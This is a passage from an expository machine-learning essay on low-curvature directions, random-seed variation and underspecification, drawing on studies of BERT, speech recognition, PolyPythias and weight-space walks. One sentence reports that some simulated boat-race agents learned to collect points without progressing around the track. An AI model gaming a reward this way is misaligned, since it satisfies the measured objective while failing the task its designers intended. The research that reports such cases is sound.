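Average curvature can change much less than the curvature along a single direction. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was 2.2 times as large on moderately different images and 7.4 times as large on very different ones. In the two-feature model, the largest eigenvalue is 1 on both sets of inputs and the sum of the eigenvalues only doubles, even though the curvature along w₂ is 10,000 times as large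 on the new inputs as on the training inputs.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Real networks can show a similar pattern when researchers repeat training with different random seeds. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights, and only the initial weights of a small classifier on top and the order of the training examples varied.

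On held-out examples from the training distribution, all 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on HANS, a test set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts such as counting shared words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, where guessing would give 50%. If shared words and sentence structure lead to the same answer on nearly all the training examples, the data barely constrain how much a network relies on each, as with the two correlated features.

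D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training objective is underspecified if models can satisfy it equally well but behave differently outside the training distribution.

The problem persists in more recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model with a two-billion-parameter decoder on 460 hours of audiobooks, using six seeds. The share of words the model got wrong varied between seeds by 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings and by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection of speech. The seed with the best result on audiobooks had the worst result on Common Voice.

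All six runs started from identical weights, so the initial weights can't explain the spread. Most of it remained without dropout, which suggests that the order of the data was the main source. Ginjala and colleagues also measured how unequal the error rates were between groups of speakers. The spread between seeds on their main measure of inequality grew by a factor of 1.2 when they trained on each recording three times instead of once, and by a factor of 1.37 when they used 460 hours of clean recordings instead of 100. Using 960 hours, with more difficult recordings included, reduced the seed's effect on most measures, though the experiment couldn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

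These results fit weakly constrained directions better than a settled posterior. In the quadratic model with batch noise, runs from a common starting point keep drifting apart along weakly constrained directions until those directions settle, so more steps can increase the spread. A posterior should narrow with more data. But each comparison used four to six seeds, and the optimizer was a variant of Adam, to which the quadratic formulas don't directly apply.

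*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison of pretraining runs, covers 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million weights. At a given size, accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, except in two runs whose loss had spiked during training.

The runs agreed only moderately on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. During that later period, each run's answers moved closer to its own final answers, so longer training made each run's answers more stable without increasing agreement between runs. However, the tests don't isolate a change in the input distribution,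 and small models may be close to guessing on many of the questions.

### Different basins or the same one

None of these seed studies measured the curvature along the directions in which their networks differed. The networks could have ended up in separate low-loss regions, or basins. If so, the near-flat directions around one network would not explain how it differs from another.

There is evidence of this for the BERT experiment. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues found that the copies that did well on HANS lie in separate basins from those that failed. McCoy and colleagues had also suggested that the loss has many equally attractive local minima.

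Each copy's behavior still depended on its seed, but probably not because training ended before the weights had settled along a near-flat direction. If small differences early in training sent the copies into different basins, training them longer wouldn't necessarily bring them together. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training scores don't determine behavior on new inputs, but only weak evidence about near-flat directions.

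### Evidence from measured low-curvature directions

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, connected disagreement between networks trained from different seeds to the curvature of the loss. For each input, they computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, removed the part along the directions of highest curvature, and took the length of what remained. This score estimates how much the prediction would vary if the weights moved randomly along the low-curvature directions.

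The experiment used four small datasets of numerical records, with 20 networks trained on each from different seeds. The correlation between the average score for an input and the spread of the 20 predictions ranged from 0.50 to 0.87, so predictions tended to vary most across seeds where they depended most on low-curvature directions. This doesn't prove that those directions caused the variation, because a prediction that is sensitive to all the weights would also have a high score. The experiment was also limited to inputs from ordinary test sets.

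The same method could help test the two views against each other by checking which of two quantities better predicts how much the seeds disagree. The first is their score, which gives all low-curvature directions equal weight, roughly as one would expect if the weights keep their random starting positions. The second is the sum of g²/h, where g is the change in the prediction per unit step along a direction. According to the sloppy-model literature, the variance is proportional to this sum under a posterior that the data have narrowed. Averaged over new inputs, g² becomes h_new, so the sum is over the curvature ratios h_new/h.

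*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* examines a network of 4,810 weights trained on small images of digits. Differences in the starting weights remained after training along about 3,000 directions. Moving the final weights along these directions had virtually no effect on predictions for held-out digits, but on images of random noise it had about as much effect as moving along other directions. On digits with inverted colors, the effect was also not dramatically smaller than for other directions. Noise and inverted colors are extreme changes, though, and the experiment doesn't show what happens with milder ones, such as a different person's handwriting.

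Huang and colleagues moved trained networks much further. They took small steps along directions that hardly change the outputs on a set of sample inputs, corrected any change in the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent, and recomputed the directions when necessary. They applied this method to a 4,611-weight recurrent network trained to remember the last pulse on each of three channels. Some walks followed a random low-curvature direction, while others aimed to make the network's internal activity as different as possible from the original's.

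The modified networks were still at least 99% accurate on normal inputs. As the pulses became weaker than in training, the random-walk network and one of the two steered-walk networks lost accuracy before the original did. Stronger pulses harmed only the random-walk network. The random walk is the fairer comparison with ordinary training because it changed the network's internal activity about as much as a new random seed does.

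Huang and colleagues allowed the task loss to rise to 0.01 during the walks, two hundred times the level at which training had stopped. The walks were therefore not confined to perfectly flat directions, and movement along stiffer ones may account for some of the lost accuracy. They also resumed ordinary training from the steered networks for 8,000 steps. The loss fell, but the weights stayed close to where the walks had left them, and the changes in internal activity persisted. In this task, the result of further training depended strongly on the starting weights.

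In other experiments, Huang and colleagues kept an agent's reward roughly constant and let its actions change. An agent trained to find the source of an odor switched to following the edge of the plume, and it did better than the original when the odor was sparse or the wind changed direction. In a simulated boat race, three of ten agents ended up collecting points without making progress around the track. These directions are flat only in reward, since the agents' actions changed even in familiar situations.

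Huang and colleagues modified an image classifier while holding all its outputs fixed on 512 images, and it kept 99.3% of its original predictions on those images. When they held only the average loss fixed, the same amount of internal change left 79.3% of the predictions intact. Two networks with equal loss can therefore disagree on about a fifth of the images used to measure that loss.

These walks show which networks lie nearby, but they don't measure how often training produces them. To test whether unfinished training is responsible, one could train several networks from slightly different starting weights and find the directions with the largest ratio for a chosen set of new inputs. If it is, copying only the weights' positions along those directions from one network to another should make the second network give the first one's answers on the new inputs, without changing its training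 loss.

### Why the effect may be small

Many low-curvature directions may be harmless on all inputs, as most of the flat directions in the linear copy of Kühn and Rosenow are. But harmless directions don't reduce the effect of the others. If random initial weights leave a typical gap of the same size along every unsettled direction, each direction that affects new inputs adds ½h_new times the squared gap to the loss on those inputs, however many harmless directions there are.

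Similar runs also often generalize alike. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a sentence-pair task. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but most of this came from the limited number of test examples. The estimated variation over the whole distribution was only 0.21 points. For the larger model it was 2.08 points, so whether runs generalize alike depends on the model even when the distribution doesn't change. On HANS, performance was also reasonably consistent in five of the six main categories, and the extreme differences came from the remaining one.

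Huang and colleagues provide a stronger counterexample, because they deliberately moved an image network along low-curvature directions. They held its outputs fixed on 512 photographs of places and changed its internal representations until these were less similar to the original network's than the representations of any separately trained network in the comparison. They did not use ImageNet to make these changes, yet the network's accuracy on it fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that the network's function was preserved well beyond the 512 photographs, but ImageNet was the original training task, so the result does not show that the function would survive a shift to unfamiliar inputs.

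Predictions can also stay accurate under new conditions when some parameters are loosely constrained, as Mao and colleagues note of sloppy models in biology. In those cases, h_new is small wherever h is small. The same could hold for a neural network when the new inputs vary mainly in the same ways as the training inputs. It does not hold for the two-feature model, because x₂ hardly varied during training but varies as much as x₁ in the new inputs.
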